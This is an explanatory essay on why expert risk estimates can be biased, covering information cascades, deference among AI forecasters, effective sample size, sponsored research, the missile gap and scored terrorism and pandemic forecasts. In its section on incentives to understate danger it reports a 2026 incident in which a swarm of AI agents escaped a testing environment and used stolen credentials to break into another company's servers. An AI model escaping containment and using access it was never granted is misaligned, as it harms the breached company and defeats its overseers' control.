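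Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reproduced this situation with paid volunteers in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one ball marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b" balls. They chose an urn at random and privately showed each participant in turn one ball drawn from it. The participant then announced a guess about which urn it was. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

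Cascades form because people reveal so little of what they know. If the first person had said "67%" instead of "serious", and the second had said "80%", everyone could have worked out each clue and no evidence would have been lost. Specialists who publish probabilities and explain their reasoning are less prone to this problem than people who can only vote yes or no. But joining a field, signing an open letter or changing jobs is a yes-or-no act, so people who count how many others have moved into AI safety may be counting people who followed someone else. Stronger evidence can also break a cascade. Someone with a clue that is right nine times in ten should follow it over the hundred people in the example, because odds of 9 to 1 are stronger than odds of 4 to 1.

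### Seeing other people's estimates

In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, for numerical answers to factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and no information about one another's answers for the rest. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* reports that when students had information about the others' answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

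The experimenters paid for accuracy, so the students had a reason to change their answers only if they thought the others knew something. This was sensible for each individual, since a person with a wild guess usually does better by moving towards the average. But the narrow range of final answers is misleading to an outsider who sees nothing else, because it suggests a precision the group never had. Unlike these students, specialists can exchange arguments as well as numbers. A colleague's argument can be new evidence about the hazard, while their number is useful only to someone who trusts their judgement.

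### Deference among people who forecast AI

The post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argues that most people have no time to form their own view on "timelines", forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level, and should name the people whose forecasts they have adopted. It adds that the same may apply to estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The post included an invitation to a survey about this, which 91 users of two online forums where people discuss AI risk answered in October 2022.

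The organisers asked respondents whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named at least about twice as often as anyone lower on the list. The organisers also thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, which would mean that respondents were deferring to fewer independent sources than the number of names suggests.

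The survey probably understates deference. Readers of these forums admire people who work things out for themselves, so those who could claim to have done so had more reason to respond. One person who probably gave that answer later said it came from confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them. This person had also absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, despite thinking they would have given both forecasts less weight on seeing them for the first time. An average that includes such answers treats them as independent impressions, although they are partly copied from other people. The respondents were also volunteers, and the question was about dates rather than the level of risk, so the survey does not reliably measure how much risk specialists defer to one another.

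### The effective number of opinions

When people copy one another or rely on the same sources, they tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers removes less error. If $n$ people's errors are equally large and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. The formula follows from the variance of an average. For independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ it is $\sigma^2/n$, and for correlated errors it is $\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$, which equals $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$.

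| Correlation between errors ($\rho$) | 10 people | 59 people | 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15.1 | 19.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent answers cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many people respond. The last two columns use the sample sizes of the Summit on Existential Security and the large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Summit's critics thought the organisers had favoured one cluster of opinion. At a correlation of 0.3, its 59 answers carry about as much information as three independent ones, and inviting 2,700 more people with the same correlation would add almost nothing. A broad survey is more informative mainly because its respondents have less in common, which lowers $\rho$.

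The correlation also determines how uncertain a figure such as the Summit's median of 25% is. If the attendees' answers differ only because of errors around one true value, and those errors are independent, the true value probably lies between about 19% and 32%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the range becomes 5% to 66%.

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a better one cannot be calculated from the Summit's answers. An error that everyone shares leaves the differences between their answers unchanged, so people's errors can be highly correlated even when their answers vary widely. Measuring $\rho$ would require the same people's answers to many questions that have since been resolved. Self-selection can also cause a shared error by shifting every member's estimate in the same direction, even if the members have never met.

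Individuals can be right to defer even when deference makes the group's combined estimate less accurate. Suppose one person has studied a hazard closely and makes errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, while nine others make independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. If the nine adopt the first person's estimate, each cuts their typical error by two-thirds, but the group then has only one person's evidence, and its average has an error of 1. If the nine had kept their own estimates, an analyst who weighted all ten by their reliability could have reduced the error to 0.7.

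A reader who assumed that the ten matching answers were independent, and each as good as the first person's, would expect an error of only 0.3. The other nine can prevent this mistake and still act on the better estimate by telling anyone who asks whose it is. If they also record what they would have said on their own, a remedy forecasters have proposed, the group keeps their evidence too.

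## Funding and career incentives

Funding could shift a field's average risk estimate in three ways. Funders may hire people who already hold a certain view, employees may adjust what they say to suit whoever pays them, and organisations that find little danger may lose their funding and close.

Hiring, adjustment and closure would each leave different evidence. Hiring changes nobody's opinion, so researchers could detect its effect by questioning applicants before the funder decides, then comparing those who were funded with those who were not. Adjustment happens within one person, so researchers could test for it using the methods suggested earlier for the income explanation, such as comparing signed answers with confidential ones. Closure is the hardest to detect because surveys reach only organisations that are still open. Measuring it would require a list of every organisation that ever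 took up the hazard, with each one's first-year estimate, to check whether low estimates predicted early closure.

Suppose many small groups study a hazard whose true probability is 5%, and their estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If donors renew grants only for the half with the higher estimates, the remaining groups' estimates average about 10%, even though every group reported honestly. If renewal depends only partly on the estimate, with a correlation of 0.5, the average is about 7%. The donors may be behaving sensibly, since a group that has shown its hazard to be negligible has little left to do. But a reader who averages the remaining estimates without accounting for the groups that lost funding will overestimate the risk.

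### Sponsored research in medicine and nutrition

The best measurements of how sponsors affect research come from medicine, where thousands of trials address similar questions and most reports disclose their funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored studies would, making the odds of a favourable result roughly 1.7 times as high.

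Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored papers than in independent ones. The ratio was 0.83, so if conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent papers, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. This estimate is based on only six papers, and the upper end of its interval is 0.98.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard assessments of a study's risk of bias could not explain the difference. These assessments cover, for example, whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether doctors knew who was getting which treatment. A trial can pass them and still compare a drug with something easy to beat. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the product with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug.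 Companies may also pay for large trials only when early results look promising, in which case part of the 1.27 reflects good judgement about which drugs to test.

The effect is less clear in some specialties than in others. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven studies of the question in surgery. Five found an association and six did not. Nine of the eleven had not searched for trials systematically, so neither group is strong evidence.

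The reported effect is larger in nutrition. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times as high when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study as when industry had paid nothing. None of the 16 intervention studies funded by industry alone reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

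These figures describe published papers and don't show what the researchers privately believed. A sponsor can get a favourable result from unbiased scientists by choosing an easy comparison. The mismatch between results and conclusions looks more like adjustment, since the writers had the data in front of them. Data also limit how far a conclusion can stray from the evidence, but someone estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has no trial results to contradict them. A sponsor's influence could therefore be larger there, though nobody has measured it.

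### The missile gap

Estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 are a closer parallel to catastrophe forecasts, because experts projected a threat they could not see, their employers stood to gain or lose by the answer, and the true number later became known. Many American officials feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Intelligence agencies projected Soviet strength in joint National Intelligence Estimates, where any agency that disagreed could add its own figure.

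The projections below come from declassified texts in three State Department documents, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Bird and Bird give the June 1961 figures and the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the affair.

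| Soviet ICBM launchers | Army and Navy | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961, as projected in February 1960 | Low end of 140–200 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1961, as projected in August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1961, as estimated in June 1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1963, as projected in August 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
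| Mid-1963, as projected in June 1961 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| Mid-1963, as projected in September 1961 | 75–125 | 75–125 | About 250 | 91 |

The services' estimates of the Soviet force matched their budget interests. The Air Force gave the highest estimates, and a large Soviet force was its main argument for more bombers and missiles of its own. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, since they competed with the Air Force for the same money and gained if the threat looked small. Low numbers also suited the Navy because its Polaris missile submarines would then be ready before the Soviet force became dangerous. The CIA, which had no weapons to buy, gave estimates in between.

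But they all shared most of the error. In August 1960 the Air Force's projection for the following summer was four times the Army and Navy's, which was more than twelve times the true number. A comparison between employers, like the one that revealed the affiliation effect among toxicologists, would have shown only the fourfold difference.

Some of the common error began with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted of factories turning out missiles like sausages. Readers also misunderstood the estimates. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, estimates before 1960 gave the number of missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, and readers took it for the number they probably would. Some of the error came from an earlier mistake about bombers. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how Air Force analysts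 had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts in effect kept the 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

#### Different evidence and different doctrines

The services could also have disagreed honestly, because they had different evidence or different ideas about Soviet aims. Their evidence did differ at first, because the Air Force had not shared its long list of suspected launch sites. In February 1960 the agencies' joint board ordered a re-examination, and a working group reviewed about 95 possible sites. It confirmed only the known test range and rated four other sites as possible and none as probable. If private evidence had been the main cause of the disagreement, sharing it should have brought the estimates together. Instead, by August the Army and Navy had cut their projection for mid-1961 to 50, while the Air Force had raised its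 own from 185 to 200.

They now disagreed mainly about what it meant to have found so little. The Army's intelligence chief wrote that the failure to find missiles was important evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart thought Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority and would build whatever force that required, so he took the lack of missiles in photographs as a sign that the search was incomplete. Spy planes had in fact not covered large parts of the country.

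The State Department's intelligence office had no missiles to buy, yet it sided with the Air Force in February 1960 and gave a higher figure than the CIA in June 1961. An agency could therefore give a high estimate without a budgetary interest in doing so. Still, a service's doctrine may not be independent of its interests. Officers who spend their careers planning nuclear attacks may find it natural that an enemy would plan one too, and a service built around that mission is likely to promote them. George Keegan, an intelligence general in the Air Force's bomber command, had trained in a group whose task, according to Kaplan, was to imagine horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then look for the evidence.

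In the summer of 1961, satellite photographs settled most of the argument over how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had. A force of 200 launchers, at eight to a complex, would have needed 25 complexes. The photographs covered over half of the likeliest areas, so analysts should have found about a dozen complexes, but they had only five confirmed or possible ones, some still under construction. In September every agency except the Air Force agreed on a current strength of 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force cut its figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50. Its budget interest had not changed since June, so much of its earlier figure must have depended on the lack of evidence. The remaining difference, a factor of two to five, better indicates how much interest and doctrine could affect estimates once the photographs were available.

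Earlier estimates had been too high, but the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* reports that those made later in the 1960s tended to be too low, even though the services still wanted weapons. The Arms Control Association concludes that the Air Force benefited from its inflated figures but that its motives are hard to establish.

Funding also affected which evidence analysts saw. The RAND Corporation, a research institute sponsored by the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and got only the Air Force's numbers. Its analysts tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50. Even an honest analyst with no wish to please the sponsor would have overstated the danger.

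Career interests sometimes improved the estimates. Kaplan writes that CIA analysts were eager to get into military forecasting, which the armed services controlled, and that the best way to do so was to catch the Air Force in an error. They had already noticed that the tail numbers of Soviet bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with nothing in between, which meant that the factory was building the planes in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

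### Donations and salaries in AI safety

In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that predictions of AI's early arrival are partly motivated by money, because optimistic projects attract more funding. One example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain would exist by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion, but many people had given up on it by 2013.

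This example is about people who promise to build something, but other critics have made a similar argument about people who warn of a danger. They argue that those with the highest estimates of the danger start organisations to fight it, that these organisations want to grow, and that donors give more when the danger looks larger.

One reader of Taylor's essay replied that most of the people he knew who expected AI to arrive soon worked for non-profits, and that many of the essay's targets were AI professors. He also objected to using the word "scam" for sincere reasoning that might be unconsciously biased. A motive for making a forecast also does not show that the forecast is wrong. Seven years after the essay, AI agents could break into another company's servers, which fits the shorter AI timelines forecast in 2019 better than the longer ones.

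In a later online argument about why AI specialists gave higher risk estimates than superforecasters, one participant thought the specialists' jobs and status depended entirely on the risk being high. Another answered that nobody who wanted to be rich and famous would choose AI safety. A third said that people in the field have skills other employers want, so they have little reason to fear for their jobs.

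Lower pay in safety work would be a good answer to the claim that greed draws people into the field, but it would also make self-selection more likely. If safety work pays less than building AI, people who are only mildly worried about the danger have a reason to take the better-paid job, and those who accept the pay cut are disproportionately people who think the danger is serious. In the basic model described earlier, a lower salary would thus strengthen the link between belief and entry and raise entrants' average risk estimate, even if everyone is honest.

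Pay also matters less after some years. A researcher whose publications, reputation and friends all belong to one field would lose more than a salary by deciding that its subject was unimportant. Salaries also don't affect which organisations donors keep funding. Donors have reason to prefer dangers that their money can reduce, so the best estimate for fundraising would be high, but not so high that the danger seems hopeless. MIRI's few respondents in Bensinger's survey gave a median estimate of 70%, which would be an odd figure to give if the aim were to please donors, although it may please those who already agree.

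These effects would be stronger if most of the money came from one funder. If one funder supplied 60% of a field's money and four others supplied 10% each, the field would have the equivalent of 2.5 equal funders by the usual measure, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The beliefs of a few grant-makers could then affect hiring in most of the field's organisations.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest charitable funder of work on AI risk, and its staff's views have also been influential. In the 2022 survey about deference on AI forecasts, two of the five people respondents named most often, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, worked there. A grantee who adopted Cotra's forecast because it seemed careful would then agree with the funder, and an outside observer could not tell whether the grantee agreed for that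 reason or for the money.

### Incentives to understate the danger

People who work for AI companies often own shares in them. An employee whose shares are worth five years' salary loses the equivalent of a year's salary if the price falls by 20%, and news that the company's products are dangerous could cause such a fall. The same three processes can therefore push estimates of risk down. Companies can hire people who are comfortable with the work, employees can keep their doubts to themselves, and a company that decided its product was too dangerous to build would leave the market to others.

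Shareholders and safety researchers don't have much to gain by distorting an anonymous survey answer, because one answer doesn't affect a share price or a donor's decisions. Financial interest is more likely to affect signed statements, or what people would like to be true. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the medians for industry and academia matched, which is some evidence that company pay doesn't have a large effect on confidential answers. However, the industry group was not limited to the few companies with the most at stake.

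Employees can also lose their jobs. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, led to a public dispute about whether they had been fired for dissent. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI defended the decision a week later, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company accused the three of a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

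The researchers disagree. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR but gave no further detail, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

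These accounts could both be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who make trouble. Deciding between them would require the wording of the policies, the material that was shared, and a record of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who were not raising safety concerns, none of which OpenAI has published.

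How the dismissals affect what other employees say depends on what those employees believe happened. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, signed risk estimates from OpenAI's staff should have fallen since October relative to anonymous ones. If most of the staff accept the company's account, signed and anonymous estimates should have changed by similar amounts.

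## Specialists' forecasts that can now be scored

Two surveys in 2005 and 2006 collected specialists' forecasts of nuclear, biological and terrorist attacks. The forecasts' deadlines have passed, so anyone can now compare them with what happened, as historians did with the estimates of Soviet missiles. The comparison cannot by itself show that self-selection caused the errors, because the organisers did not ask outside forecasters the same questions.

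### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. He and Senator Sam Nunn had written the 1991 law that funds US efforts to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, and he wanted to draw attention to the spread of such weapons. Lugar (2005) explains in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* that he chose people whose opinions he respected, from the right and left and several countries, but no serving officials. He did not intend the survey as a scientific poll. Eighty-five people replied. Lugar telephoned some of them to encourage them, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a reanalysis from Johns Hopkins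 University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

| Type of attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Answers to each of the ten-year questions ranged from 0 to 100%. Of the 79 people who answered the question about a nuclear attack, four were certain there would be one and one thought it impossible. When Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from Lugar's charts, the type of attack and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation. The results therefore depended much more on who answered than on the question, so a different 132 people could have produced quite different averages.

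Some of the answers may not have been real estimates. About 12% of them fell between 50 and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands, and some people may write "50%" to mean they have no idea. If the 13 people in that band on the ten-year nuclear question all wrote 50%, leaving them out lowers the mean from 29% to 25%. The median chemical forecast was also the same for ten years as for five, as if the second five years added no risk.

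The panel largely agreed with Lugar about policy. Of the 84 people who answered a question about spending, 66 said their country spent too little on non-proliferation and nobody said it spent too much. About 40% wanted to at least double the budget. Asked for the top priority, 27 of the 85 named the programme that Lugar and Nunn had created or one of its aims, and Nunn was on the panel. People who had learned from good evidence that the risk was high would also want more spending, so these answers don't show that the forecasts were biased. But some people, such as the political scientist John Mueller, thought the United States was overreacting to terrorism, and it is striking that nobody in such a large panel said the budget was too big.

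Michael Krepon, one of the 85 respondents, revisited the survey in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), when most of the five years had passed without an attack. He explained the pessimism by citing the political scientist Richard Betts's remark that the people interested in the question are those "inclined to be worried about it". In 2005, the journalist Carl Bialik had suggested a financial explanation, arguing that a greater risk makes arms experts' knowledge more valuable and helps them get funding. The respondents knew that Lugar would publish their names but not their individual answers, which weakens Bialik's explanation.

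### How much the absence of attacks proves

Booker and colleagues report that none of the four kinds of attack had happened by 2024, but this depends on how Lugar worded the questions. The nuclear question covered a nuclear explosion in any attack by a government or terrorists. The biological and chemical questions covered only major terrorist attacks with numerous deaths. The radiological question covered only terrorist attacks with a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, that affected a major portion of a city. The 2013 sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people but does not count, because the Syrian government carried it out.

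The chlorine trucks that insurgents blew up in Iraq in 2007 are harder to classify. They killed dozens of people, but mostly through the blast rather than the gas. If they count as a major chemical attack, one of the four events (25%) happened. The panel's average forecast for the four was 33%, so the panel would look well calibrated.

Even if none of the events happened, that is only weak evidence that the panel overestimated the risk. If the four risks were independent, the means imply a 20% chance of ten years without any attack (0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602), and the medians imply 33%. But a terrorist group able to make one such weapon might be able to make another, so the risks were probably related, which raises the chance of no attack. If the three less likely kinds of attack happened only in decades that also had a radiological attack, the means would imply a 60% chance.

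Suppose a sceptic had put the combined risk at 10%. The sceptic would then have given a quiet decade a 90% chance, which is 1.5 to 4.5 times the chance implied by the panel's estimates. The evidence for the sceptic is stronger if we assume that the panel's yearly risks continued after 2015. If the risks are independent, the chance of nineteen quiet years is about 5% using the panel's mean estimates and 12% using its medians. However, Lugar did not ask for the probability of an attack over nineteen years.

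Booker and colleagues judge the panel more harshly, calling its predictive ability poor and saying that, to predict well, the vast majority should have given no answer above 10%. But one period without an attack is weak evidence against forecasts of around 30%. In their own illustrative calculation, which started from the panel's answers and updated on the absence of an attack, the average ten-year nuclear risk fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

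Lugar also estimated the combined risk of an attack at as much as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. The figures are close to the 48% and 67% you get by treating the survey's medians as independent risks, although Lugar had warned that the risks were not independent. Of 119 later documents that mention the survey, 105 used or cited it without rejecting its methods, and only 14 criticised it.

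### New nuclear states

Lugar's panel also forecast how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. This is a better test than forecasting a single attack, because a count shows how far off the forecast was. The median forecasts were two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The actual number for all three periods was one, North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. Bunn (2018), in *For Security's Sake*, counted nine nuclear-armed states, the same number as thirty years earlier. There were still nine in 2025.

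The five-year forecast was reasonable, since 65 of the 83 people who answered had predicted one or two new nuclear states. Only 8 of 77 had predicted fewer than two over ten years, and only 3 of 63 over twenty, so about 90% of the ten-year forecasts and 95% of the twenty-year forecasts were too high. If countries acquire nuclear weapons independently of one another, and the panel's median forecasts were the correct averages, the chance of seeing no more than one new nuclear state was about 9% over ten years and under 2% over twenty.

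But countries do not decide independently whether to build nuclear weapons. One member of the panel wrote that if Iran got the bomb, the system of treaties and inspections would almost certainly collapse and "the race will be on". If many others forecast six new nuclear states because they expected Iran to set off such a race, the panel made one large mistake about Iran rather than five separate ones. In that case, the probability of under 2% overstates the evidence against the panel. Even so, nearly everyone erred in the same direction, and the error grew with the length of the forecast, as it would if people who expected the worst had extended a trend that never developed.

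### Terrorism after September 11

The Terrorism Index of 2006 covered more conventional attacks. *Foreign Policy* magazine and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation in Washington, chose the participants for their expertise in terrorism and national security. The center called the survey "nonscientific" but weighted the answers so that liberals counted no more than conservatives. According to the center's *How Safe is America from a Terrorist Attack?*, 79% of participants thought an attack on the scale of September 11 was likely or certain within five years, but no such attack has happened since.

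Mueller's collection of forecasts, *Terror predictions* (2012), gives the full results. Of the 116 respondents, 41% called an attack in the United States by the end of 2011 "somewhat likely", 29% "very likely" and 9% "certain". Another 16% called it "somewhat unlikely", 5% "very unlikely" and nobody chose "no chance". If the five answers they chose mean 60%, 85%, 100%, 35% and 5% respectively, the average forecast was about 64%, which left a 36% chance of no attack. No attack occurred, so the respondents who were certain were wrong, but this one outcome is weak evidence of how accurate the other forecasts were.

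The answers to a second question are much stronger evidence. In the spring of 2006, 57% of the panel thought that an attack on the scale of the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, was likely or certain in the United States by the end of that year. If the chance was 50% every eight months, the probability of no such attack by the end of 2011 was well under 1%. The deadliest attack of those years, a shooting at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, killed 13 people. Most of the panel therefore greatly overestimated how often such attacks would occur, unless the risk fell soon after the survey.

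Self-selection may have contributed, but the public was alarmed too. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, another member of Lugar's panel, cites polls in which more than 80% of Americans expected another major terrorist attack in the near future (Allison 2018, in *Nuclear Terrorism*). Mueller and Stewart (2012), in *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11*, find the alarm of late 2001 understandable but fault the experts for dismissing the possibility that the attack was an aberration. Specialists and the public had both just seen the deadliest terrorist attack in American history, which could have led specialists to the same error whatever their reasons for entering the field.

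The two surveys are also not independent tests, because at least eight people belonged to both panels, including James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, and Ashton Carter, a future defence secretary. Specialists outside these circles sometimes disagreed with the alarm. In 2008 a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, whose staff also worked on these weapons, replied in 2010 that past programmes had shown how hard biological weapons are to make and spread, and that scientific progress alone did not justify exaggerating the threat.

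### The alarms that people remember

Mueller's collection covers 1974 to 2011 and consists mostly of warnings that did not come true. Theodore Taylor, a designer of nuclear weapons, said in 1974 that it was already too late to stop people from making a few bombs in secret. William Perry, a former defence secretary, put the chance of a nuclear terrorist strike by 2010 at 50%. At a meeting in November 2003, nearly three-quarters of more than 200 business and government executives thought a major attack on the United States was likely before the end of 2004.

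The collection shows that prominent people often raised false alarms, but it can't show how often specialists were wrong, because Mueller gives no rule for what he included. Suppose perfectly calibrated specialists issue 100 warnings, each about an event they consider 20% likely. About twenty of the events happen, and a critic can compile a long list of the other eighty. To measure accuracy, the critic would need all 100 warnings and the forecasts of people who expected nothing to happen.

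Some entries in the collection are not failed forecasts. In February 2010 the director of national intelligence told senators that al-Qaeda and its allies had made it a priority to attempt a large attack on American soil within six months. Three months later, a man trained by the Pakistani Taliban left a car bomb in Times Square in New York, but it failed to explode. Another entry, from 2004, is a sceptic's suggestion that September 11 had been so surprising that nobody could repeat it. Others are threats by Osama bin Laden, which were hardly meant as accurate forecasts.

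People also remember warnings that came true, especially after a disaster, when journalists and official inquiries look for whoever gave them. In 1999 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that Americans would probably be killed on their own soil by hostile attackers, possibly in large numbers. In 2004 Hart, Rudman and two co-authors wrote an article saying that al-Qaeda could and would detonate a weapon of mass destruction in the United States, which is why the two men appear in Mueller's collection. A collection of warnings that came true would include the commission's report but not the article. Lugar's survey avoids this problem because its panel answered fixed questions in advance and he published the cautious answers along with the alarming ones, though the panel was far from a random sample.

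### Epidemics and climate

Specialists have also underestimated disasters. In April 2020, 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public made four forecasts for Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter's study, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The table also shows the members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| | Experts' median | Numerate public | Whole public | Actual |
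|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

The median expert expected fewer than half of the deaths that occurred, but was closer than the median member of the public on every question. The public thought the disease was several times as deadly as it was, but expected only a small fraction of the infections. These errors partly cancelled out, so a survey that asked only about deaths would have made the public look almost as well informed as the experts.

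The experts were also overconfident. For each of the four questions, each person gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the numerate public's only 0.7. An earlier survey, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, had a similar result in March 2020, when British healthcare workers forecast better than other people but still underestimated what was coming.

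Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and the sample included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists. Few people become statisticians out of fear of epidemics, so the results are better evidence about expertise than about self-selection.

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed 41 American researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease. Between March and May 2020, their combined forecasts of US deaths that year ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. All were too low, as about 337,000 deaths had been reported by the end of the year.

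Their combined forecasts did allow for a worse outcome. In mid-March the combined chance of more than 250,000 deaths was 45%, and the range of likely outcomes included the true figure in all five surveys. McAndrew and Reich had averaged the individual forecasts into a single distribution. When forecasters disagree, this average is wider than most of their individual distributions, which may be why the American group's ranges did so much better than the British experts' individual ones.

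The researchers also improved quickly. Their first four forecasts of the number of cases by the end of the week were 51% too low on average. In the next nine, the average error was 2.5%. They learned the right answer every few days, whereas someone who forecasts nuclear terrorism may work for decades without any event they forecast occurring.

Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, by contrast, were too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Seven of the predictions were best-case scenarios, and four of those were still too high. A constant inclination to worry does not easily explain why the same profession was too pessimistic about this epidemic and too optimistic about the next.

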